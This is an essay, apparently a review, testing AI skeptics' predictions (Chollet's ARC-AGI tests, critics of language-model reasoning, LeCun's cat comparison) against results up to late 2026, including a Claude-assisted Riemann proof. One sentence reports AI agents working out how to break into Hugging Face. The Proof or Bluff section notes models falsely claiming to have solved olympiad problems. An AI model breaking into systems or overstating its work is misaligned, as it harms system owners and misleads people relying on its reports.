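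| Test | Date | System and conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| | 2024 | Best prize entry, limited computing | about 54% |
| | December 2024 | o3 preview, $26 a puzzle | 75.7% |
| | December 2024 | o3 preview, $4,560 a puzzle | 87.5% |
| | 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, $0.52 a puzzle | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Best published result | 3.0% |
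| | 2025 | Best prize entry, limited computing | 24% |
| | Mid-2026 | Leading models | over 90% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best leading model at release | 0.5% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

The prize entries score lower than the commercial models partly because the contest limits them to modest hardware. Nicky Case and Nora Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), report 31.5 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 contest leaderboard after combining the previous year's winner with a program that has no neural network. Chollet's definition and the contest both take efficiency into account, although his 2019 formula counts a system's experience, not its electricity. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026),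 a survey of ARC results, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency more than a thousandfold.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It shows the model the state of the game, passes back its chosen action, and determines what it can remember from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, so Astra lost its hidden reasoning after every move. The provider's harness also preserves that reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the model's context window.

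OpenAI had already argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), that the same features explained the poor results of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but ARC Prize then ran Astra both ways itself and found a 37-point gain. Astra scored 96.7 percent on the provider's harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". News reports compared the 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses.

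The standard figure is better for comparing companies' models, since every model gets the same conditions. The higher figure seems more relevant to whether AI can do the task at all, because the people who set the human baseline remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and a model allowed to do the same is in a more similar position. ARC Prize reports both figures and believes that a future AGI should manage with the notepad alone.

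The organizers had also expected people to keep needing far fewer actions than AI, even after AI began to finish the games. They admit that this didn't happen. On 96 percent of levels, Astra on the provider's harness needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. That baseline is fairly demanding because it leaves out people who gave up or failed.

### A moving target or a planned series

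Chollet announced the replacements for ARC in advance, so he could hardly have invented them to explain away a score, although three tests in seven years, each replaced as machines mastered it, look a lot like moving goalposts. In his 2019 paper, he called ARC "a work in progress", promised more tasks, and suggested that a better test would let the solver interact with the puzzle and receive feedback, much of which ARC-AGI-3 does. Work on ARC-AGI-2 started in 2022, two years before o3's result, and the team began designing ARC-AGI-3 before it released ARC-AGI-2.

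The case against him is about publicity more than method. ARC Prize named its test after AGI and then said that passing it isn't AGI, so people understandably feel cheated. It also says that its series evolves "in tandem" with AI. If there is always another version, no score on any of them could show that AGI had arrived.

Chollet's December 2024 test addresses that problem, because it ends the series when the designers can no longer think of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. By this measure the designers are under pressure, since each version has lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before o3 passed the prize threshold, ARC-AGI-2 lasted a little over a year, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months on the more generous harness. ARC Prize is now considering how to test "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation". Most people can't improve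 an AI system or produce an important invention. If the next test demands that, the designers will have stopped looking for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and Chollet should say whether such tasks are running out.

Tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI haven't run out yet. People still beat the best models on some trick questions about everyday life, and no robot can do household chores that most adults find easy. It's unclear whether physical chores count, since Chollet's sentence doesn't mention bodies. His test also depends on how hard people search for such tasks, because failing to think of one doesn't prove that none exists.

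### Whether models solve the puzzles the intended way

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubted ARC scores before any machine did well. In 2023 her group pointed out that a program might solve one puzzle about, say, "inside and outside" without grasping the idea (*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*). The group built ConceptARC, which has 30 easy puzzles on each of 16 concepts.

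In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), from the same group, gave these puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each model for its answer and for the rule behind it in plain English. Members of the team then judged whether each rule used the intended idea, used another pattern that happened to fit the examples, or failed to fit them.

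One puzzle works like the invented one above. A person wrote that you remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude gave much the same rule. Gemini ranked the shapes by size, broke ties using the colours' code numbers, which were arbitrary labels, and removed the first two. Its rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer.

Given the grids as numbers, o3 got 75.6 percent of the puzzles right, while people, who saw pictures, got 73 percent right. But about 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or faulty rule, compared with about 7 percent of people's. The gap may be smaller, since the researchers could not classify about 19 percent of the rules behind people's correct answers. People might also have used number tricks if they had seen numbers.

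When the models received pictures, their scores fell sharply, and o3's dropped to 29.2 percent even with programming tools. Yet o3 gave the intended rule for 40 percent of the puzzles, and often failed to draw the correct grid after finding the rule. The failures that skeptics quote can therefore understate a model's ability, just as high scores can overstate it.

This is the best evidence for the view that ARC scores overstate what models understand, and the group had raised the concern before the scores rose. But the evidence is limited, because nearly three-quarters of o3's correct answers did rest on the intended idea, and the models date from 2025. Astra's results are harder to explain as patterns that happened to work, because it had to keep acting on its picture of a game's rules over many moves, and it recorded those rules in its notes in a compact code of its own. *PotARCin* (2026)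 follows up by testing whether solvers can apply a rule they have inferred to closely related puzzles.

### What Chollet changed his mind about

In June 2024 Complexity Digest's *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence* (2024) summarized Chollet's view that language models would never be truly intelligent, though other approaches might be. Around the same time he said on a podcast that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years by drawing the whole field into language models. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026) repeated that remark in TechRadar in October, but Chollet's expectations about AGI have changed a lot since o3. In August 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his estimate of the time until AGI had fallen from about ten years to about five. By then he and Knoop had founded a company,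 Ndea, to build AGI themselves.

Chollet's published views on danger did not change in the same way. In November 2023 he wrote that AI needed no more regulation than databases or transistors, apart from reckless uses and monopolistic behaviour by some companies. His long article on o3 does not mention danger. His 2017 essay had given two main kinds of reason for calm, that machines were narrow and that progress runs into bottlenecks. By his own account, o3 undermined the first, since it could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize went further in September 2026, when he praised Astra in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* for "how efficiently it learns", which is nearly Chollet's definition of intelligence.

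That ought to make Chollet somewhat more worried than he was in 2017, unless his argument depended almost entirely on the bottlenecks, as it may have. Someone can consistently believe that AGI is five years away and that it will improve slowly once it arrives, but the case for not worrying now rests almost entirely on the second belief. Testing that belief would take evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research faster than new obstacles slow it down, which puzzle scores don't provide.

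The verdict on ARC-AGI-1 as a test is "met". The verdict on Chollet's claim about what passing it would show is "revised with reasons", though he has since described the 2019 test as more basic than he did at the time. His later test for AGI is "not met". On risk, the verdict is "never promised concern", because he built ARC to measure progress and never said a high score would frighten him.

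## Claims that language models cannot reason or do mathematics

Between 2022 and 2025 several research groups tested language models on school sums, planning problems, olympiad proofs and logic puzzles, and concluded that the models could not really reason. A group at Arizona State University said that language models can't plan. Researchers at Apple said first that the models imitate solutions from their training text, and later that even reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle is hard enough. Mathematicians and computer scientists in Zurich and Sofia found that models couldn't write valid proofs. Each group had good evidence when it published. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

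### Stacking blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State published *PlanBench* (2022), a test of whether language models can plan. In its main task, Blocksworld, the model reads a description of stacked blocks and must list the moves that rearrange them, one block at a time. A program checks every move, so a plan that only sounds right fails. The group found GPT-4 and an earlier model "pretty ineffective" at reasoning about actions.

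OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Within weeks, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* ("LRM" means large reasoning model) that o1-preview had solved 97.8 percent of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, compared with about 63 percent for the best earlier model. It also solved 52.8 percent of problems in a disguised version, which keeps the same rules but replaces the words for blocks and moves with unrelated ones. No earlier model had reached 5 percent on that version. On ordinary problems that needed 20 moves or more, o1-preview solved about 24 percent. The researchers called its overall performance "a quantum improvement" that was still far from a perfect score.

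The disguised version is a good test for pattern matching, because anyone who works strictly from the rules should do equally well on both versions. o1-preview scored 98 percent on the original and 53 percent on the disguised version, which suggests that it relied partly on familiar wording. But earlier models scored under 5 percent on the disguised version, and familiarity can hardly explain the improvement to 53.

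### How developers train reasoning models

Developers start with an ordinary language model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that must pass certain tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem. The program marks them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to make whatever led to right answers more likely. Nobody has to write out worked solutions or mark the individual steps. Over many rounds, the model learns to write long working and correct it.

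Language models learn to imitate what people have written, but they can also be trained on problems with checkable answers, which rewards them for being right even if they use a method nobody wrote down. This weakens the argument that models can only replay solutions they have seen, although such training works best on tasks that a program can grade.

Researchers disagreed about how much new ability this training created. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) compared ordinary and reasoning models given the same total computing, and counted a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts was right. The two kinds of model did about equally well on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. The reasoning models did better on a 2024 school competition, and their lead was larger on the 2025 one. But models did worse on the 2025 competition than on the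 2024 one, while people did better, so some of the 2024 questions may have leaked into the training text.

### School sums with the numbers changed

Some of the same Apple researchers had looked for leakage in October 2024. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 questions in GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems. They filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each question, 5,000 in all, and tested 25 models on them. They also made a harder set by adding two clauses to each question, and another set by adding a remark that sounds relevant but isn't.

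In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
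| Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that current language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. When further training on somewhat easier problems did not help one small model with harder ones, they also suggested that more training data would not improve reasoning.

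Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied that the drops in score from changing names and numbers could be due to chance. The original score comes from only 100 questions, and a model that is right 95 percent of the time will typically score about two points above or below that on a sample that small. In a later version of their article, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions, which they don't share.

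Luck can't explain the 32 points GPT-4o lost when problems included irrelevant remarks. Models of that period were clearly easy to mislead, but so are people. Around 1980, French researchers told young schoolchildren how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was, and most of the children worked out an answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they would not expect a schoolchild who understood mathematics to be confused by a change of names, but they report no test of schoolchildren.

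The paper's own figures also show that the problem shrank as models improved. Adding two clauses to each question halved the small models' scores but barely affected o1-preview's. When the paper came out, the strongest models already nearly passed the test that changed the numbers in the questions.

### Proofs marked by hand

School competitions such as the one in Apple's comparison ask only for a final number, which a model can reach by a guess or a faulty argument. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whole proofs instead in *Proof or Bluff?*. They gave 11 leading reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad as soon as the organisers released them, so the answers could not have leaked, and had experts mark the proofs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25 percent of the points and every other model less than 5. The models kept claiming to have solved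 the problems, whereas human contestants usually know when they are stuck. Petrov and colleagues concluded that current models had "substantial limitations" in writing rigorous proofs.

It was a careful test, and its conclusion was limited to the models of the day. It went out of date within four months.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 six Apple researchers, four of whom had worked on *GSM-Symbolic*, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models on puzzles whose difficulty they could raise in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks it takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each size.

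Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models did as well as reasoning models on easy puzzles, that reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones, and that accuracy for both fell to about zero on the hardest. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The researchers concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Marcus titled his post about the paper "A knockout blow for LLMs?"

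The best-known reply to *The Illusion of Thinking* is *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Alex Lawsen, who credits Claude with most of the writing, later said he had meant it as a joke, but two of its objections were serious. Some of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles in the tests had solutions too long for the models to write out. A tower of 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, so a limit of 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) leaves about two tokens per move, but writing a move takes several. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the moves, they did well.

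The other objection was that some puzzles were impossible. In one, actors and their agents cross a river, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. This puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the test counted models as failing when they didn't solve it.

Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the towers of more than 12 disks and the crossings with six or more pairs. They explain that "the puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs, where the puzzle as they had set it up becomes unsolvable. But they defended their main finding, and here their case is stronger than their critics'. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, well within the limit, and often made their first mistake about 40 moves into a 255-move solution. They also failed crossings with three pairs, which take 11 moves.

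However, performance can collapse sharply even if the models are still reasoning, because small errors add up. Someone who makes each move correctly 99 percent of the time will finish a 5-disk tower about 73 percent of the time, an 8-disk tower about 8 percent of the time and a 10-disk tower almost never. This explains the results on the towers better than those on the river crossings, where the solutions are short.

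In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues tested a way to correct models' errors on long tasks in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They had several fresh copies of a cheap model vote on each move of a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. People had supplied the method and split up the work, so the model didn't discover the solution itself, but the result shows that engineers can work around the errors without improving the model.

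### From olympiad medals to open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six proof problems for the best school students in the world. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had solved five of them and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. The olympiad's coordinators marked DeepMind's answers, and DeepMind's announcement, cited in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), used the word "officially" in its title. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its answers, so its score was the company's own claim, though a plausible one because it published the proofs.

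Petrov's group had meanwhile graded the publicly available models. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 31 percent, too low for a bronze medal. Two other researchers then reported that the same model could solve five of the six problems, enough for gold, if they made it check and rewrite its own proofs.

Models then began solving research-level problems. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of difficult problems written by professional mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. When Epoch added the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved about 98 percent. The two figures come from slightly different sets of problems because Epoch had corrected the benchmark after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, but those corrections could not account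 for so large a rise.

Unsolved problems are a better test than benchmarks because their answers can't leak, but companies can still misreport the results. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had instead found solutions that were already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, marks one as "open" when he doesn't know of a solution, and he had missed these. LeCun joked that OpenAI's staff had been "hoisted by their own GPTards".

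The skeptics were right about that claim, but three months later there was a real case. Harmonic's AI system, working with GPT-5.2, proved Erdős problem 728 with little human help, and the mathematician Terence Tao could find no earlier proof. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and in September 2026 OpenAI said that its agents had resolved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reported in November that mathematicians thought the researcher's proof looked correct but had not fully checked it.

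### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a rule implying that the prime numbers are spread as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, but no readable proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a Lean proof follows from the axioms.

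Lean cannot check whether the theorem stated in a file is really the Riemann Hypothesis, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out on the day of the announcement. Lean's users checked this themselves within about a day, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a shared library that experts had already vetted, and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, so a bug in any one of them is unlikely to explain the result. Two of the checkers come with mathematical proofs that they cannot accept a false argument.

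Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers, again with Claude's help, had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines by 25 November, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking this version the next day. A readable account of the ideas ran to 265 pages and still had gaps. A physics student claimed to have found a fatal flaw. Singal (2026) writes in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that this claim was popular with people who think AI progress is mostly hype, but the experts he cites say the proof holds.

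The Clay Mathematics Institute has yet to decide whether to award its $1 million prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). There is little doubt about the proof itself. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the Lean check as the closest thing to confirmation available for now.

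Mathematicians mostly complained that the proof doesn't explain anything. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics asks "why?" and that "this doesn't answer it at all". The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the remark from Quanta. His criticism is fair, but the proof is still a chain of valid reasoning even if nobody understands it yet.

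The result surprised nearly everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), notes that forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected a proof around 2035, and that Tao had said 35 days before the result that a proof needed something beyond current AI and would come "maybe 2050".

### What the critics said next

Kambhampati's group shifted its criticism to cost and reliability. In October 2024, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reported that o1 had improved planning significantly, but at a steep cost and without any guarantee that its plans were correct. It recommended pairing the model with a separate checker that rejects bad plans until the model produces a good one. The group had been studying this arrangement before o1 existed, so it didn't invent the recommendation to explain away o1's results. Claude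 and Lean worked in much the same way on the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude proposing steps and Lean rejecting the invalid ones. The arrangement has therefore done very well, and it has shown that a model whose output isn't guaranteed to be correct can still contribute to work that is guaranteed. The verdict on planning is "partly met", because the published scores on disguised and long problems were still low. The verdict on the group's response is "revised with reasons".

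The Apple researchers narrowed their claim to the unaided model. Asked why they hadn't let models write programs, they said that a teacher who asks a student to solve an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. That is a fair way to study a model, but it is a poor guide to what AI can do in practice, because people give models computers. Their 2025 work also made roughly the same claim about reasoning models that their 2024 work had made about ordinary ones, using harder tasks. They had said in 2024 that fixed tests leak into training data, which justified new puzzles, so the change counts as "revised with reasons".

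Their older claim has fared worse. *GSM-Symbolic* defined logical reasoning as taking logical steps toward a "novel" goal, and distinguished it from memorization by that novelty. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about as novel a goal as there is, and the kernel has checked every step. Alpöge supplied some of the reasoning, but by his account Claude supplied the crucial steps. The claim that language models are incapable of genuine reasoning looks wrong by the paper's own definition. The verdict is "met".

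Petrov's group had the least to revise, because it had described only the models of early 2025. It kept testing newer models through its platform MathArena, which *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) presents. The verdict on valid proofs is "met".

Marcus, who had emphasized Apple's results, called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" two days after the announcement. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) then argued that the proof took extensive human guidance, that current AI could not have done it alone, and that it doesn't mean AGI has arrived. He is right that Alpöge did much more than type in a request: Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude to a promising simple case before it, in his words, "far outpaced me". Marcus also objected that the proof was 250,000 pages long and "hardly elegant", but Alpöge said the next day that this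 figure had been a joke. Marcus had no way to know that, but his argument now rests on the human guidance. That is a weaker objection than "cannot reason", since human mathematicians also need colleagues to point them in the right direction.

### Whether mathematics was ever a warning sign

None of the three groups said in these works that they would worry about catastrophe if a model learned to plan or prove theorems. They were writing about what models could do. The verdict on risk is "never promised concern" for all three groups, and for Marcus on this point.

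The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study said that an AI solution to a famous open problem would barely change their estimates of the danger, and the concerned group's estimate didn't rise either. If the Riemann proof counts as AI's work, those skeptics can remain unworried without contradicting what they said.

Yudkowsky disagrees about what had been promised. After the announcement, he wrote in a post that Zvi reproduces that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He had used it as an example in December 2024, when he asked people to imagine how they would feel if they heard that an AI had proved it. But the 2023 study suggests that plenty of people on both sides who had thought hard about the danger did not see great mathematics as a sign of it.

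His reason for worrying is more persuasive than his history. He argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can test with a clear result, including making better AI. Developers can measure whether a change makes a model train faster or score higher, so they can reward a system for finding such changes much as they reward it for right answers in mathematics. A skeptic can reply that AI research is slower to check than a proof, because an experiment may take weeks and a lot of computing. The skeptic can add that nobody has a program that can grade a plan for taking over the world. How far the training will extend beyond mathematics and code depends largely on how much else people can check easily.

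Planning is more directly connected to danger than proof is, because a system that couldn't plan could hardly pursue a goal against its owners' wishes. The claim that language models can't plan became much less reassuring in July 2026, when agents worked out for themselves how to break into Hugging Face.

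## Cat-level intelligence

Yann LeCun has compared AI with a house cat since at least 2022 and has always said the cat is ahead. The Riemann proof doesn't affect the comparison, because cats can't prove theorems.

### From cats to rats

In a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun said that machines couldn't yet reproduce even the learning that goes on in a cat's brain. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) quotes the best-known version, a post of 5 February 2023 in which LeCun wrote that before human-level AI "we will have to reach Cat-Level & Dog-Level AI", and that "we are nowhere near that".

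In May 2024, Jan Leike, who had just resigned from OpenAI, wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied that people first needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". Readers argued over the remark in the comments on Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*.

By the summer of 2026, LeCun was comparing AI to a rat instead of a cat. He told the BBC that no robot understood the physical world even as well as a rat does, according to DCNews' *Modelele actuale de AI „nu sunt inteligente*. A rat is a lower standard than a cat, which suggests he was not moving the goalposts.

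In his 2023 post, LeCun predicted the order in which abilities will arrive. In his 2024 reply, he said it did not yet make sense to work on control. He did not say in either that a machine as clever as a cat would worry him.

Taken literally, the 2024 version is very easy to meet. LeCun had already published a design for a system that might go well beyond a cat, in a 2022 paper called "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". Two months before he answered Leike, he presented it at Harvard in a lecture whose subtitle described AI that would be "steerable and safe" (LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*). So he was already working on control, which he told Leike was premature. He would probably say that a diagram isn't a design until somebody makes it work, and it is fairer to judge him by that reading.

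### What the cat has

LeCun says cats have a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some ability to reason, and the ability to plan. He often adds that animals learn quickly. He wants to see all of this in a robot. "Where is a robot that's as good as a cat in the physical world?" he asks in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*.

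The mental model matters most because LeCun thinks planning depends on it. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) defines a "world model" as something that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. To plan, the system tries out sequences of actions in the model and picks the one that ends nearest its goal. It has to break large goals into smaller ones. In LeCun's Harvard example, a man in a New York office who wants to be in Paris must first get to the airport, which means finding a taxi, which means going down to the street. A cat does something similar on a smaller scale when it works out a route to the top of a wardrobe.

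He thinks language models learn in the wrong way for this. He gave the BBC the example of a pen balanced on its tip. Any small child knows it will fall, but nobody knows in which direction, so a program that has to predict the exact next picture will nearly always be wrong. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts only a summary of what comes next, so it can predict that the pen will fall without predicting the direction. Language models don't need such a summary because the number of possible next words is limited, and a program can give each one a probability.

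LeCun also argues from size. A cat has about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 connections each, for a total of 1.6 trillion connections, and GPT-4 was rumoured to have about 1.8 trillion parameters. "So maybe we are at the size of a cat," he said in 2024, and he concluded that the models must lack something more basic than size. Mark Liberman, the linguist who co-founded Language Log, pointed out that a connection between living neurons is far more complicated than a parameter. If so, the models may still be smaller than a cat's brain.

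The other argument is about data. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as many bytes through her eyes as a language model is trained on, although a person would need 170,000 years to read the model's training text. But children born blind also learn that cups fall and doors open. Although they don't learn from text alone, since they have touch, hearing and movement, they show that the number of bytes passing through the optic nerve can't be what matters.

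### How to test for a cat

Psychologists test what babies expect by showing them something impossible and timing how long they stare. In a 2023 press report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, LeCun cited one such finding, that nine-month-olds are surprised by an object floating in mid-air but five-month-olds are not. He said nobody had any idea how to give machines this capacity, and that there would be no cat-level or dog-level AI until somebody did.

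His own laboratory made a start within two years. In February 2025 Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues at Meta tested V-JEPA, a network trained only on ordinary videos. They showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, and measured how far each clip departed from the network's predictions. Guessing would score 50 percent. V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip 98 percent of the time on IntPhys, a benchmark in which objects vanish, change shape or jump from place to place. It scored 62 percent on clips more like the films that psychologists show to babies, some of them about gravity. In June 2025 Meta published a harder benchmark, IntPhys 2, on which most models did no better than chance and people were nearly perfect.

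Acting in an environment is harder for AI than watching one. In 2019, researchers in London and Cambridge released the Animal-AI environment, a simulated arena in which a program has to find food in tasks taken from animal experiments. Some tasks require a detour around a barrier, and others require remembering food that has rolled out of sight. In a 2022 study, 52 children aged six to ten were about as good as the programs at simple navigation and much better at detours and hidden food. The children and the programs both did badly at using tools. In 2024, other researchers had chatbots steer the simulated animal. The chatbots completed some tasks without special training but still did worse than the children. That result is probably out of date, given how well GPT-6 Astra played the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Scores for real cats would also be more useful than scores for children.

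Today's chatbots can keep notes about a user for months, but a cat remembers things without knowing they will matter. In a 2017 Japanese study, researchers let cats eat from some bowls and not others, took the cats away, and brought them back 15 minutes later. The cats spent longer at the bowls they hadn't emptied. A robot could take a similar test, as long as nobody told it beforehand what to remember.

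Speed of learning is simpler to measure, in hours. One of Liberman's readers reported that his cat had learned in a day or two to keep off his keyboard, and that his wife was less strict about it. In 2025 *Nature* published results for Dreamer, a program with a learned world model, which taught itself to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft by predicting the results of its actions. This took about nine days of continuous play, while an expert human needs less than half an hour. People can pass on what they know about Minecraft, and Dreamer started with no knowledge of the game, but kittens also learn without instructions.

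### Robots in the kitchen

LeCun also often says that a ten-year-old can learn to load a dishwasher in ten minutes and AI can't, Business Insider reported. Robots have improved at this since he began saying it. In January 2026, the robot company Figure released a video of a humanoid robot emptying and refilling a dishwasher for four minutes without a person controlling it. Figure chose which video to release, so the video shows that a robot can do the job, but not how often one would succeed in an unfamiliar kitchen. A few months earlier, a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO, a home robot from the company 1X. It took five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher, with a person controlling it remotely.

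The 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge set 50 household jobs in simulated homes, and the winning entry earned 26 percent of the available points, including partial credit for unfinished jobs. LeCun's approach has had some success with real robots. Meta trained a second version of V-JEPA on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. In laboratories that weren't in its training data, robots using it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place 65 to 80 percent of the time, which is less reliable than a cat's jumping.

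Given these results, LeCun is still right about robots, but it is less clear that he is right about the reason. He has called language models almost useless in robotics, according to Alnilin's *الذكاء الاصطناعي “ليس ذكياً”، فما القصة؟*, another report of the BBC interview. Yet the winner of the BEHAVIOR challenge used a robot-control model built on a language model, a common way to build such systems. Nobody has yet shown that either approach will reach cat-level intelligence.

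### What he said language models would never do

LeCun's narrower claims have held up less well. Later in the 2022 interview, he said everyone knows that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He argued that no text explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". About a year later, ChatGPT was giving the right answer. Current models tend to add that the object may stay behind if you jerk the table hard enough. His reasoning was also wrong, because even if nobody has described that exact case, people have written a great deal about trays, trains and tablecloths, and a model can combine what they wrote.

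In March 2023 Yann LeCun gave GPT-4 a puzzle about seven gears in a ring, each meshing with its two neighbours, and asked which way gear 7 turns if gear 3 turns clockwise. Neighbouring gears must turn in opposite directions, which is impossible in a ring with an odd number of gears, so none of them can turn. When asked plainly, GPT-4 gave a direction. It answered correctly after a user told it to think step by step and said that the question came from LeCun, who doubted its abilities. Later models don't need the hint, though the puzzle was probably in their training data.

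His most general claim comes with a formula. The Harvard slides announce that language models "are doomed" because they write one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

Small errors do add up in this way, as they probably did in the Tower of Hanoi tests. But the formula assumes that a model can't go back and fix a mistake, and reasoning models can.

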